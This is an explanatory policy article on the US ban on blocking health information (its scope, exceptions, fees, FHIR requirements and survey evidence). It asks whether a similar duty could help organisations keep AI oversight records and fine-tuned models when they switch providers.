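# Would rules against information blocking work for AI oversight records and fine-tuned models?

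## What information blocking is, and what AI oversight needs to keep

In US health law, information blocking is a practice that is likely to interfere with access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or an official exception covers it. A hospital that refuses to send a patient's chart to a rival clinic may be blocking information. So may a software company that charges a departing customer a very high fee for its own data. Congress banned the practice in 2016. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) writes the rules, and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) investigates possible violations. Both offices promised to step up enforcement in their *Enforcement Alert* (2025).

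Organisations that use AI are getting into a similar position. A bank or a government office may run part of its work through a model hosted by another company, which may also hold the records needed to check that work. When the organisation changes provider, the old provider can keep those records or hand them over in a form nobody can use. The question is whether a duty modelled on the health rule could prevent that.

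### Why anyone would hold on to a patient's record

An electronic health record is the digital version of a patient's paper chart. According to *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, an ONC explainer, it typically holds diagnoses, test results, medications, allergies, doctors' notes, scans and billing details. Ideally, one record would follow the patient from the family doctor to the emergency room to the pharmacy, but each hospital keeps its own charts in software bought from a vendor, so somebody has to assemble a full history from several systems.

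A vendor gains when its customers find it hard to leave. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leaving Epic, the largest US vendor, at anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to over $1 billion for a large health system. That covers licences, consultants, redesigned workflows and data conversion. A vendor that makes exports slow or expensive adds to that cost. Customers complained to ONC about this kind of conduct. ONC's *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) lists fees each time a user sent, received or searched for a record, high prices for connections to local laboratories, and charges for extracting data in order to move to another product. ONC thought that differences in cost explained some of the price differences, but not all of them.

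Hospitals have their own reasons to block information, since a patient tends to return to the hospital that holds their records. *Asymmetric Interoperability as a Strategy Among Provider Group Health Information Exchange*, a study of how medical practices send and receive records, describes how some practices make it easy for new patients to join and hard for existing ones to leave, because patients who leave a network can cost it millions of dollars a year. ONC described one hospital's software that could send secure messages to a large network of doctors but didn't let users type in an address. They had to pick from a drop-down list that held only doctors in the hospital's own network. Other hospitals cited privacy law to justify refusing to share records for treatment, even though the law expressly permits this sharing.

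A record can be missing without anyone having blocked it. Two hospitals may apply the same technical standard differently through no fault of their own, and ONC did not count that as blocking. A high cost of leaving a vendor doesn't prove misconduct either. Epic's defenders argue that hospitals choose it freely after long evaluations, and that any system this complex is expensive to replace. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who are otherwise severe critics of the company, concede that these arguments have merit. A rule therefore has to identify conduct that makes leaving harder than necessary. This is difficult to judge from outside, and it will be for AI providers too.

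### From subsidy to ban

The US government paid for much of this software. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, it offered hospitals and doctors incentive payments for adopting certified record systems and making meaningful use of them, and by the end of 2014 it had paid out more than $28 billion. Adoption among acute care hospitals rose from roughly 10% in 2008 to 96% in 2021, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. The exchange of records between hospitals lagged behind adoption, and in December 2014 Congress asked ONC to find out how much of this was deliberate.

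ONC answered in April 2015, acknowledging that it could prove little. It had received about 60 unsolicited complaints in the previous year, but it had mostly heard from only one side and lacked the contracts and cost data needed to settle them. It still had "little doubt that information blocking is occurring", and it warned Congress that existing federal law did not cover many forms of it. Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017), who ran the first national survey on the subject, also described the practice as largely legal at the time.

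Congress closed the gap with the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The ban, now in the U.S. Code's section *Information blocking* (2019), covered changes of supplier from the start. Its examples of blocking include restricting the export of "complete information sets" and restricting moves from one record system to another. ONC then took years to write the exceptions. It first set the rule to apply from 2 November 2020 and later, as its *FAQ Topics* page records, moved the date to 5 April 2021. For the first 18 months, the rule covered only a core list of data elements. ONC's *A New Day for Interoperability* (2021) presented this period as time for hospitals and vendors to gain experience. The full scope took effect in October 2022.

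That is 13 years after the first subsidy. By 2018, two vendors, Epic and Cerner, together had over 70% of US acute care beds. The ban came after buyers had made most of the big purchasing decisions, which matters for how early a similar rule for AI would need to come.

### Access, portability and interoperability

People use these three words loosely, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

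The Code of Federal Regulations' part on *Information Blocking* (2020) defines access as the ability or means to make health information available for exchange or use. It separately defines use as the ability of that information to be "understood and acted upon". A vendor that hands over a file nobody can interpret has given access of a sort, but the recipient still cannot use the information.

Portability is the ability to take something out of one service and use it in another. For data, the international standard ISO/IEC *Information technology — Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability* (2017) requires only that the transfer be easy and that nobody have to enter the data again.

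Interoperability is the ability of two systems to exchange data and use what they receive. For health software, the U.S. Code also requires that this work "without special effort on the part of the user". Interoperable systems often exchange data continuously. Portability is the ability to move data from one system to another, which can happen once and without connecting the two. An organisation leaving a provider for good mainly needs portability, while one that uses two providers side by side also needs interoperability.

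Both depend on more than a readable file. ISO/IEC distinguish syntactic portability, where the new system can decode the format, from semantic portability, where it also gets the meaning right. Suppose a hospital exports a blood test as "glucose: 5.5", measured in millimoles per litre, where 5.5 is a normal result. The new hospital's software opens the file without error but assumes milligrams per decilitre, where a normal result is about 99 and 5.5 would be a medical emergency. Including the unit in the file would prevent this mistake, provided that both systems read the unit in the same way.

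Portability also comes in degrees. According to ISO/IEC, a customer with enough money can move almost anything to an equivalent service, so data and applications should be judged by the cost and risk of moving them rather than classed as portable or not. ISO/IEC add that calling something portable is meaningless without first working out exactly what has to move.

### What an AI customer would have to take along

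For AI, the things that have to move fall into two groups: records about the system, and the system itself.

An AI system's oversight records are the records needed to check it. The most basic is the log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and returned, and which model version and settings it used. Providers can replace a model without changing the name customers use to call it, so a log without the version would not show which model produced an answer.

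An evaluation result is the outcome of a defined test of a particular model in a particular setup. To use a score such as "94% correct" later, a customer also needs the test cases, the instructions given to the model and the rule for marking answers right or wrong. Other oversight records include version histories, which show what changed and when, and incident reports, which show what went wrong.

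Customers often build and store their evaluations on the provider's own platform, and providers sometimes close these platforms. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would discontinue its Evals platform. Existing evaluations were scheduled to become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and programming interface were scheduled to shut down on 30 November. Customers had just under six months from the announcement to export anything they wanted to keep.

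A fine-tuned model starts from a base model, a general model that the provider has already trained. Further training on a customer's own examples adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. (Some methods leave the base model unchanged and put the changes in an adapter, a small add-on that works only with a matching base model.) With a hosted service, the customer generally has the examples and the provider has the weights. Moving to another provider can therefore mean moving the data and training a new model. Microsoft, for example, invited customers who were fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o models elsewhere to bring their training data to its Foundry platform and fine-tune there. Even with the same base model and examples, the new model may not treat every borderline case as the old one did.

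The comparison with health records fits fine-tuned models less well. A patient's chart is information about the patient, and a faithful copy does the same job as the original. A fine-tuned model makes or shapes decisions, and it is also evidence of how past decisions came about. A complete set of records and a copy of the model cannot replace each other.

### A benefits office that has to move

In a hypothetical example, a public benefits office uses AI to screen claims. Its provider hosts a model that the office has fine-tuned on several years of its caseworkers' decisions. For each claim, the model returns a risk score between 0 and 1 and a short reason. Claims scoring below 0.6 go to quick approval, and the rest go to a caseworker for a closer look. The office has the claim files and the training examples. The provider has the weights, the detailed logs and the evaluation results. The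 office must now move to another provider.

The office could be in this position for any of four reasons. It may have chosen to leave for a better or cheaper service. The provider may be retiring the model or may have become insolvent. Or a government may have ordered the office to stop using the provider, or the provider to stop serving the office.

These cases differ in how much time the office has and how much help it can expect. An office that leaves by choice can set its own date and run the old and new systems side by side. A provider usually gives notice before a retirement, but it sets the timetable. OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service, and that existing fine-tuned models would keep running only until it deprecated their base models. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the notice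 in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. If a provider becomes insolvent, there could be nobody to answer an export request. A government order could end the service before the office has requested an export.

### Three tests of whether oversight survives

Whatever the cause, three tests show whether people can still check the office's system after the move.

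*The office can reconstruct a past decision.* Say a claimant appeals a six-month delay that began when the model sent the claim for closer inspection. The office should be able to show what information the model received, which version processed it and under what instructions, what score and reason it returned, and what the caseworker then did. A good log is enough for that. But a log can't show whether the score would have been different had the claimant listed another address. To find that out, somebody has to rerun the old model with the address changed.

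*The office can compare the new system with the old one.* OpenAI advises customers changing models to run representative requests through both and compare the outputs before switching. Two systems can have the same overall score and still decide many claims differently. Suppose each sorts 950 of 1,000 test claims correctly into quick approval or closer inspection. If both get the same 50 wrong, every claimant gets the same outcome as before, but if they get entirely different claims wrong, 100 people get a different one. To tell these cases apart, the office needs either the test claims and the old system's answer to each, or a period when it can run both systems. Even perfect logs of real cases might not be enough, because they may not include the rare or difficult claims on which the systems are most likely to differ.

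*The office can continue its monitoring without a gap.* Suppose the office checks every week whether the model sends disabled claimants for closer inspection more often than others. When a new system takes over, the checks might stop for several weeks because nobody has connected its logs. Another failure is harder to notice and resembles the glucose result. The old system's score estimated the chance that a claim contained an error, while the new system's score, also between 0 and 1, measures the model's confidence in its own answer. If the office keeps its threshold at 0.6, the weekly chart will continue without a break, but the office won't be able to tell from it whether the treatment of disabled claimants has changed.

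## How the US ban on blocking health information works

A hospital that changes its record software has much the same problem as the benefits office, but it has a law to invoke. With some exceptions, the U.S. Code bans practices that are likely to interfere with the flow of records. The ban covers only certain groups of organisations, and only if they knew the practice was likely to interfere or, in the case of vendors and exchanges, should have known.

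### Whom and what the ban covers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Part 171* defines the three groups the ban covers: care providers such as hospitals and doctors, developers of certified health software, and health information exchange organisations. Health insurers are not on the list. The ban covers a developer if at least one of its products is federally certified at the time of the conduct. Certification is voluntary, so a company that never sought it is outside the ban even if it stores millions of patient records, unless it also runs an exchange. A hospital that writes software only for its own use counts as a care provider, not a developer. An exchange has to connect more than two unaffiliated organisations that can share records with one another, so a private link between two hospitals doesn't qualify.

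A practice can be an act or an omission. To interfere means to "prevent, materially discourage, or otherwise inhibit". This is broad, so a vendor may be interfering if it leaves an export request unanswered for two months, or if its prices make a small clinic give up on the request. The conduct only has to be *likely* to interfere, so investigators don't need to show that any patient's record failed to arrive.

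The ban covers only identifiable patient data in what HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, calls the designated record set. This set consists of medical and billing records, and other records that an organisation uses to make decisions about patients. The ban doesn't cover psychotherapy notes or anything compiled for a lawsuit. If a hospital's software estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and doctors act on the estimate, it probably belongs to the protected record. A test report on how often the software is right across 10,000 patients probably doesn't, because it isn't about any one of them. A hospital could thus have a legal claim to some of an AI tool's outputs but not to its evaluation results.

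The knowledge requirement differs between the groups. A vendor or exchange is liable if it knows, *or should know*, that a practice is likely to interfere. A care provider is liable only if it knows that the practice is both likely to interfere and unreasonable. Suppose a hospital's records office accepts requests only by fax. If the staff know this slows things down but sincerely think it a sensible precaution, the hospital has not blocked information. A vendor with the same policy could not use that defence. Cases against hospitals are therefore harder to prove, even though hospitals also have reasons to hold on to patients' records.

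### The ten exceptions

Congress told the health department to identify reasonable and necessary activities that do not count as blocking. There are now ten of these exceptions. Six cover refusing or delaying a request: preventing harm, privacy, security, infeasibility, health IT performance and protecting care access. Three cover how an organisation fulfils a request: manner, fees and licensing. The tenth lets an organisation insist on answering through TEFCA, a national framework that links exchange networks, if both sides belong to it. This exception does not apply when the request uses the federal standards for FHIR interfaces.

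An organisation must meet all the applicable conditions of an exception for as long as it relies on that exception. Failing to meet them is not automatically a violation. ONC's *Information Blocking Exceptions* describes the exceptions as voluntary. Conduct that fits an exception is protected, and officials judge other conduct case by case.

Some of the ten exceptions are fairly specific to medicine. The harm exception lets a clinician withhold information that could endanger a patient or someone else, and it also covers data that an organisation reasonably suspects is corrupt or belongs to the wrong person. The performance exception covers maintenance and similar downtime. In December 2024, ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, added the care access exception through its *HTI-3 Final Rule*, for organisations that withhold records to protect people from legal action over reproductive care. The TEFCA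 exception is tied to health care's own exchange networks. The remaining six are closer to the reasons an AI provider might give for refusing a departing customer's request for its logs.

An organisation can refuse to share information on privacy grounds only under certain conditions. It can refuse if the law sets a precondition that hasn't been met, such as the patient's consent, if the patient asked it not to share, or if HIPAA permits it to turn down a patient's request for their own record. A developer that HIPAA doesn't cover can follow its own privacy policy, but only if it disclosed that policy to customers before they agreed to use the product. An organisation that relies on a missing precondition needs written criteria or a note in each case of what was missing. If the problem is a defective consent form, it must make reasonable efforts to supply a valid one. These conditions fairly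 directly address a practice described in ONC's 2015 report, in which hospitals cited privacy law to avoid sharing information that the law allowed them to share.

Under the security exception, a protective measure must relate directly to safeguarding the data, fit a specific risk and apply to everyone alike. A vendor can rely on a written policy that follows recognised standards and is based on risks it has assessed. Without a policy, it must have concluded in each case that the measure was necessary and that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access to the data. For example, a vendor could require a security review of every outside app that connects to its system, but could not limit that requirement to apps that compete with its own.

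*Infeasibility.* eCFR's *Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests*, the government's online text, gives five grounds:

- An event beyond the organisation's control, such as a disaster, a war, an internet outage or an act of a government authority, has in fact impaired its ability to respond.
- The organisation cannot clearly separate the requested data from data that it must not or need not share.
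- A third party wants to change records and not just read them. (A care provider asking its own contractor for this is a different matter, and the contractor can't use this ground.)
- The organisation has offered at least two alternative ways of getting the data, and it does not give the kind of access requested to a substantial number of similar requesters.
- The request is infeasible in the circumstances, given its cost, the organisation's resources and several other factors.

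For the last of these grounds, the organisation must have written down its reasoning before it replied. It may not consider whether agreeing would help a competitor or cost it a fee. If it refuses on any of the five grounds, it must send the requester a written explanation within ten business days.

The ground for government acts could affect the benefits office. If an authority orders a provider to stop serving a customer, a similar exception for AI could excuse the provider from handing over the records just when the customer most needs them. The drafters of an AI rule would have to decide whether such an order also stops the export. The ground for inseparable data could also be a problem, since a provider that stores several customers' logs together might be able to cite its own poor filing as a reason to withhold them.

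### Formats, fees and licences

Under the manner exception, an organisation must provide data in the manner requested unless it is technically unable to do so or can't agree on terms with the requester. In either case, it must offer an alternative without unnecessary delay, following a fixed order. The first option is certified technology that uses a standard the requester chooses. If the organisation can't provide that, it must use a format published by the federal government or an accredited standards body. The last option is another machine-readable format that both sides accept, supplied with the means to interpret it.

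Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if the two sides agree on the manner requested, they can agree on almost any price. If they don't, and the organisation falls back on an alternative, its charge has to satisfy the fees exception. So a requester who thinks a quote for custom work is too high can turn it down and get something more standard at a regulated price. This design seems meant to avoid setting prices for every kind of custom work.

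The fees exception allows a reasonable profit. The fee must follow objective criteria that apply uniformly to similar customers, and it must bear a reasonable relation to the organisation's costs. It can't depend on whether the requester is a competitor, or on how much money the requester stands to make from the data. A vendor can't charge for extra work that its own non-standard design causes, unless the requester agreed to that. The exception also leaves out some fees altogether, however modest they are. Two of them matter to a departing customer:

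- a fee for using the certified export function in order to switch software
- a fee to export or convert data that the parties did not agree in writing when the customer acquired the system

A requester such as a new vendor might need more than the data, for example the right to use an interface or the technical documents that explain it. Under the licensing exception, the technology's owner must begin negotiations within ten business days of a request and negotiate a licence within thirty. The owner can charge a royalty based on what the technology is worth in the licensee's product, but not on the bargaining power that comes from controlling the only means of access. It may not bar the licensee from competing, or require it to deal only with the owner or hand over its own intellectual property. A non-disclosure agreement is allowed if it specifically lists the claimed trade secrets.

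All of this concerns the tools needed to reach and use the records. It gives a hospital that leaves a vendor no general right to keep running the vendor's program. That program is the closest counterpart in the health system to a fine-tuned model, and the ban mostly leaves it with the vendor.

### Penalties

Vendors and exchanges face a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation. In setting the amount, the department must consider the extent of the blocking and the harm it caused, including how many patients and care providers it affected and for how many days. A million dollars is small compared with a large hospital's software contract, so how well the fine deters blocking depends a good deal on how many violations the inspector general finds in one course of conduct.

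The inspector general refers care providers to another agency instead of fining them. That agency can apply what the law calls disincentives, all of which currently involve Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A hospital can lose its status as a "meaningful user" of electronic records, which lowers its Medicare payments. Clinicians in Medicare's merit-based payment scheme can lose the same status. An accountable care organisation, a group of providers that shares in the savings when its patients' care costs less, can be excluded from Medicare's savings programme for at least a year. A care provider that takes part in none of these schemes faces no disincentive under the current list.

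Developers found to have blocked information could also lose their certification, according to a headline on Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability* page. For a vendor this could be worse than the fine, because hospitals need certified software to qualify as meaningful users. But the sanction hurts the vendor through its customers, who would have to find new software, although the statute directs the department not to penalise care providers when a developer's product fails to meet the certification requirements. And because the ban covers developers only if they have a certified product, a vendor that lost all its certificates would not be subject to it as a developer for later conduct.

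ONC also publishes the names of offenders and a description of what they did, once a settlement or penalty is final.

### The technical duties behind the ban

The certification rules add to these prohibitions by requiring the software to have certain functions, two of which matter most.

One is a standard interface called FHIR, which the health software standards body HL7 first released for comment in 2012. FHIR divides a record into small units called resources, such as a patient, an observation or a medication request, which another program can fetch over ordinary web connections. The glucose result from the earlier example would be an observation, with separate fields for the test name, the number and the unit.

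ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) describes how FHIR became mandatory. In 2015 ONC adopted certification criteria for interfaces but did not prescribe a standard. Companies then developed a shared guide to using FHIR, and many adopted it. The Cures Act of 2016 called for interfaces that make records available "without special effort", and in May 2020 ONC required FHIR, along with a common guide to applying it and a method for fetching many patients' data at once. Vendors certified to the relevant criteria had until May 2022 to provide this to customers, a deadline ONC later extended to the end of that year.

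The FHIR requirement covers only a core list of data elements. The second function, the export of electronic health information, is meant to cover the rest. Certified software with this function must let a user export all of one patient's electronic health information at any time without the vendor's help. It must also be able to export every patient's information at once, which a hospital needs when it leaves a vendor. The files must be computable, meaning that software can process them, but ONC did not prescribe a format. Each vendor can use its own format as long as it publishes an up-to-date description.

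A ban with no technical requirements behind it would be much weaker, partly because violations would be harder to prove. If there is no agreed format, a vendor that hands over a strange one can say that this is how its system works, and an investigator has to decide whether a better export was practical and whether the vendor should have known. If there is a required format, the investigator can test the file against it. Parts of the ban itself would also mean little without standards. The statute's examples of blocking include setting up software in "nonstandard ways" that make exchange more burdensome, and the manner exception directs the parties to published formats when they can't agree.

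A common format also reduces the number of programs needed to move data between vendors. If ten vendors each use their own format and customers may move from any one to any other, 10 × 9 = 90 converters are needed, one for each pair in each direction. With a common format, each vendor writes one program to export and one to import, for a total of 20. For twenty vendors, the totals are 380 without a common format and 40 with one.

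After 2015, the industry agreed on a shared guide before ONC required one, which counts somewhat against this argument. But ONC had already required interfaces and listed the data they had to cover, and an agreement among companies does not bind those that stay out. Customers have a right to a full export of their data, but because no format is prescribed, the recipient still has to work out how to read it.

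### A hospital gets a high quote

A hypothetical hospital is leaving its vendor after eight years and asks for all its patients' records. The vendor quotes $600,000, but the contract does not mention export fees.

The ban covers the vendor because it has certified products. Medical and billing records are protected information. Giving the quote is an act, and a charge this large is likely to discourage the hospital from taking all its data, even if the hospital could afford it. No law requires the charge. The vendor knows the hospital is leaving, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the effect.

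If the $600,000 is for running the certified export function, the fees exception doesn't apply, because the hospital is exporting the records to switch software. A $600 charge would fail for the same reason. The vendor might reply that the money is for converting the records into the new system's format. That doesn't help it much either, since the parties never agreed in writing to a conversion fee when the hospital acquired the vendor's system.

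Now suppose the original contract did include a conversion service at $600,000, and the work costs the vendor $80,000. The written agreement removes one objection, but the fee must still be reasonably related to cost, and this one appears not to be. The vendor has a better argument under the manner exception, which lifts the limits on fees if the hospital asks for a custom conversion and accepts the price. If the hospital rejects the price, the vendor has to offer an alternative. The free export remains available in either case.

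Failing to meet an exception still would not automatically lead to a finding against the vendor, because the case would be judged on its facts. On these facts, the hospital's complaint looks strong. If it won, it would get its records without an export fee, but in the old vendor's format. It would probably have to pay somebody to convert them, because the law leaves customers with much of the cost of moving data into a new system.

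### The changes that ONC proposed and put off

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule known as HTI-5, which would narrow the exceptions, though its larger purpose was to cut certification requirements. ONC wanted to address "reported misuse and abuse" of the definitions and exceptions. It proposed to abolish the TEFCA exception, revise the manner exception and change the definitions of access and use. It also targeted two of the grounds for refusing a request as infeasible. One applies when third parties want to change records, and the other when an organisation has already offered two alternatives. The law firm McDermott concluded that the proposals, together with new ONC guidance, would leave fewer circumstances in which an organisation could deny a request.

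The ground for third parties matters to anyone selling software that works alongside a hospital's main record system. A program that drafts a doctor's notes is of little use if it can read the chart but can't add the note to it. ONC said its revisions would help care providers use such third-party software. The ground for two alternatives has a similar effect. Once a vendor has made its two offers, it can justify refusing the next request for a certain kind of access partly by showing that it gives hardly anyone that access.

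The known objection came from the EHR Association, which represents vendors of medical-record software. In a statement on the final rule, the association (2026) said it had raised issues with the information-blocking changes and was glad that ONC had deferred them "to allow time for additional consideration", but it didn't specify the issues. The changes would have removed some of the vendors' grounds for refusing requests, which is a reason to want the details before giving the objection much weight. The objection could still be right, because letting outside software write to a medical record adds risks beyond those of letting it read one.

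ONC released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that it cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises another seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described even these changes as much reduced from the original plan. The rule postpones the decisions on information blocking. It amends the regulations on certification and TEFCA but not those on information blocking in Part 171, so all ten exceptions remain in force. ONC may return to the exceptions in a separate proposal on interfaces and information blocking, which WEDI (2026), a health data industry group, listed with a tentative date of November 2026.

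## What surveys and usage data show

Fewer organisations report information blocking than before the ban took effect, and hospitals exchange records electronically far more than they used to. It is much less clear how much the ban contributed to these changes.

Nobody can count violations nationally because, as ONC explained in *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges*, someone would have to check each case against every part of the legal definition. Researchers have instead asked people in the industry whether they have come across conduct that looks like blocking to them.

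### Reports from exchange organisations

Health information exchange organisations are well placed to observe information blocking because they connect with many vendors and hospitals. Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer surveyed their leaders and received 60 responses, a response rate of 57%. Half of the respondents said that vendors routinely blocked information, and a quarter said that hospitals did. The most common complaint about vendors was that they sold products with limited interoperability. For hospitals, it was that they pressured other care providers into adopting particular software.

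A second survey ran from May 2019 to February 2020, and 89 of 106 eligible exchange organisations responded. ONC hadn't yet finalised its rule and wanted a baseline. Price was the main complaint, with 42% of respondents saying that vendors often or routinely charged unreasonable prices and another 40% saying that they sometimes did. MedCity News reported that 55% said at least some vendors engaged in blocking, and 14% said most or all did. ONC's researchers acknowledged that an exchange organisation may not know when a refusal has a legitimate reason.

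Exchange organisations also reported more blocking where vendors faced more competition. In relatively competitive regions, 47% reported high levels of blocking by vendors, compared with 16% in regions with little competition. Vendors with rivals nearby may have more to gain from withholding data, or organisations that deal with many vendors may have more chances to fall out with one. Either way, the result gives buyers little reason to expect competition alone to prevent blocking.

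ONC and its partners repeated the survey in 2023, when 76 of 90 organisations responded, and in 2025, when 77 of 87 did. ONC published the results of all three rounds together in June 2026. The share of organisations reporting any potential blocking fell from 91% in 2019 to 71% in 2025. The share reporting blocking by vendors fell from 91% to 62%, and the share reporting blocking by hospitals fell from 58% to 49%.

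The 2019 survey produced two figures for vendors, 55% and 91%, because an organisation that had trouble with only a few of the vendors it dealt with counts towards the 91% but not the 55%. The narrower measure has also fallen. In 2025, 27% of the organisations that had experienced blocking said that some, most or all vendors engaged in it.

In all three rounds, about 30% of organisations that had experienced blocking by vendors described it as routine. ONC takes this to mean that fewer companies now block information, but that some of the remaining blockers do it all the time. That seems plausible, but fewer than 80 organisations answered, so each answer shifts the share by more than a percentage point.

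In the 2023 survey, ONC also asked exchange organisations how far blocking had decreased since the rule took effect in April 2021. According to ONC's *Perceptions of Information Blocking in 2023* (2024), 63% answered "minimally" or "not at all", 36% didn't know, and only 2% had noticed a larger decrease. These answers weaken the case that the rule caused the fall between 2019 and 2023, because the same organisations supplied the 2023 figures.

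### Reports from hospitals

The second series comes from the American Hospital Association (AHA), which surveys hospitals about their technology each year with ONC's support. The chief information officer usually answers. In each of the first three rounds, between 2,000 and 2,500 hospitals answered the blocking questions, with response rates between 50% and 58%. ONC weighted the answers to represent all non-federal acute care hospitals. The table, drawn from ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026), gives the share of hospitals that at least sometimes saw each group engage in possible blocking.

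| Group engaging in possible blocking | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four groups below | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |
| Vendors | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Care providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Exchange organisations | 19% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| National networks | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

The overall figure more than halved in four years. But the series has no measurement from before the ban, because the first round began the month the ban took effect.

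The figures for care providers fell by two thirds in one year and rose at the end, probably partly because the questionnaire changed. In 2021, hospitals rated all four groups in a single list. In 2022 and 2023, when the figures were low, care providers had a separate question, according to ONC's notes on the earlier rounds. For 2025, AHA put them back in the list and added a "not applicable" option for hospitals that had never tried to get information from a given group.

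Hospitals' answers about specific practices show a steadier decline. The share that saw care providers refuse to exchange information fell from 26% in 2021 to 15%, then 9%, then 6%. The share that saw them favour their own partners or referral networks fell from 32% to 12%. Both kept falling between 2023 and 2025, while the overall figure for care providers rose. So the new wording may well explain the rise in 2025, and may explain some of the large drop in 2022.

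Hospitals and exchange organisations disagree about how common blocking is. In 2023, 30% of exchange organisations said vendors routinely blocked information, compared with 2% of hospitals. A hospital deals mostly with its own vendor, which wants to keep it as a customer, while an exchange organisation has to get data out of many vendors' systems. Some vendors also run exchange networks, so they compete with the organisations judging them. Neither group is neutral, and the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

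### Price complaints persist

The two groups agree on which practices vendors use most. This table shows the share of respondents who saw vendors use each practice at least sometimes.

| Vendor practice | Exchange organisations, 2019 | Exchange organisations, 2025 | Hospitals, 2021 | Hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable prices | 81% | 59% | 28% | 22% |
| Artificial barriers | 65% | 40% | 19% | 12% |
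| Restrictive contract terms | 51% | 30% | 20% | 16% |
| Refusal | 52% | 27% | 10% | 7% |

Price was the most common complaint in every round of both series. Among exchange organisations, reports of outright refusal fell by almost half, and complaints about price fell by about a quarter. Nearly all of the fall in price complaints had happened by 2023, when the rate was 60%. Hospitals' complaints about price did not change significantly between 2023 and 2025 either.

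This pattern fits the way the rule works, because customers can easily recognise and prove a refusal but usually can't see the vendor's costs, which determine whether a fee is reasonable. Some of these complaints must therefore concern fees that the law allows. A hospital that thinks $80,000 is too much for an interface may be wrong about what it costs to build. An AI rule that bans unreasonable export fees would have the same problem, which a rule that makes a defined export free would mostly avoid.

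### What hospitals and patients can now do

Data on use don't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as blocking. In 2024, 81% of hospitals let patients connect an app to their records through a programming interface, and 70% did so through FHIR, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. Nearly all hospitals (96%) let patients download their records, but only 56% let them import records from elsewhere. These figures describe what hospitals offer, so a hospital counts even if none of its patients has ever connected an app.

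Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* that patients look at their records online much more than they did a decade ago. Much of this happens in patient portals, where patients read their records inside the hospital's own system. Portals give patients access but don't move any data to another system.

Exchange between hospitals has grown as well. Patel and colleagues at ONC report that 76% of hospitals send, receive, find and integrate outside records in 2025, more than three times the share a decade earlier. Between 2018 and 2025, the share using national networks to send records rose from 35% to 75%, while the share using mail or fax went from 71% to 73%. Hospitals seem to have added national networks while continuing to use mail and fax.

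The national framework TEFCA has grown particularly fast. The share of hospitals taking part rose from 20% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, and another 37% planned to join. Exchange organisations have been more hesitant. Healthcare Innovation reported from the 2025 survey that 22% were taking part and 24% were unsure whether they would. The number of records exchanged through TEFCA passed one billion in 2026.

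### What a billion records leaves out

Detecting whether anyone is obstructing requests requires the failure rate, because a count of exchanged records leaves out the requests that failed. Suppose hospitals make 100 requests in one year and 90 succeed, and a few years later they make 1,000 and 800 succeed. The count has grown almost ninefold, but the failure rate has doubled from 10% to 20%.

The total also counts every record equally. If a patient has been treated at four hospitals, and a new clinic's software automatically fetches a summary from each before each of three appointments, that could add twelve records. Most would repeat the same allergies and diagnoses, and the doctor may not open any of them. Some of the growth may not be new exchange, because a hospital that moves its traffic from an older network to TEFCA adds to TEFCA's total without sharing more than before.

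Doctors' accounts suggest that the records they receive are often hard to use. In 2024, more than 8,000 family physicians answered questions about their software as a required part of keeping their board certification, so the results avoid the usual bias from who chooses to respond. Only 13% said that medication information from outside sources often arrived automatically, was easy to find and was easy to reconcile with their own records. About four in ten said that obtaining outside information took substantial effort.

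Obstacles to exchange have also become less severe for hospitals, but most have not gone away. Patel and colleagues compared seven obstacles in 2023 and 2025, among them mismatched formats, trouble identifying the right patient and the need for custom interfaces. Fewer hospitals called each one a major barrier in 2025, and more called it a minor one. In AHA's questionnaire, a major barrier greatly reduces or prevents exchange, and a minor one is a persistent nuisance.

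None of these figures covers hospitals that are leaving their vendor. Networks such as TEFCA mainly help a doctor find the records of a patient they are treating, while a departing hospital needs every patient's complete record at once. Exchange could even increase as hospitals become more dependent on one vendor. The share of hospitals sending records through a vendor's own network, which links that vendor's customers, rose from 43% in 2018 to 62% in 2025. A hospital that exchanges records easily because its neighbours all use the same product may find it harder to choose a different one. AHA's 2025 questionnaire includes a more relevant question, on whether hospitals have used bulk export to switch systems.

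### Did the ban cause the decline?

The ban took effect nationwide on the same day, so there is no group of similar vendors or hospitals without it to compare against. The surveys therefore can't show how much of the fall in reported blocking was due to the ban.

The share of exchange organisations that said vendors routinely blocked information fell from 50% in the first survey to 29% in 2019, and was 30% in 2023. The whole decline on this measure came before the ban applied. Vendors may have changed their conduct in advance, as ONC has suggested, because Congress had passed the law in 2016. But the decline could equally have come from better technology, pressure from customers or differences between the first two surveys.

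ONC has been fairly open about the alternatives. In *Updated Insights on Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking*, it offered three explanations for the steep drop in hospitals' reports about care providers between 2021 and 2022:

- Care providers changed their practices because of the rule.
- Hospital leaders learned the legal definition and realised that some frustrating conduct did not meet it.
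- The 2021 figure was too high by chance, and the next one was closer to the truth.

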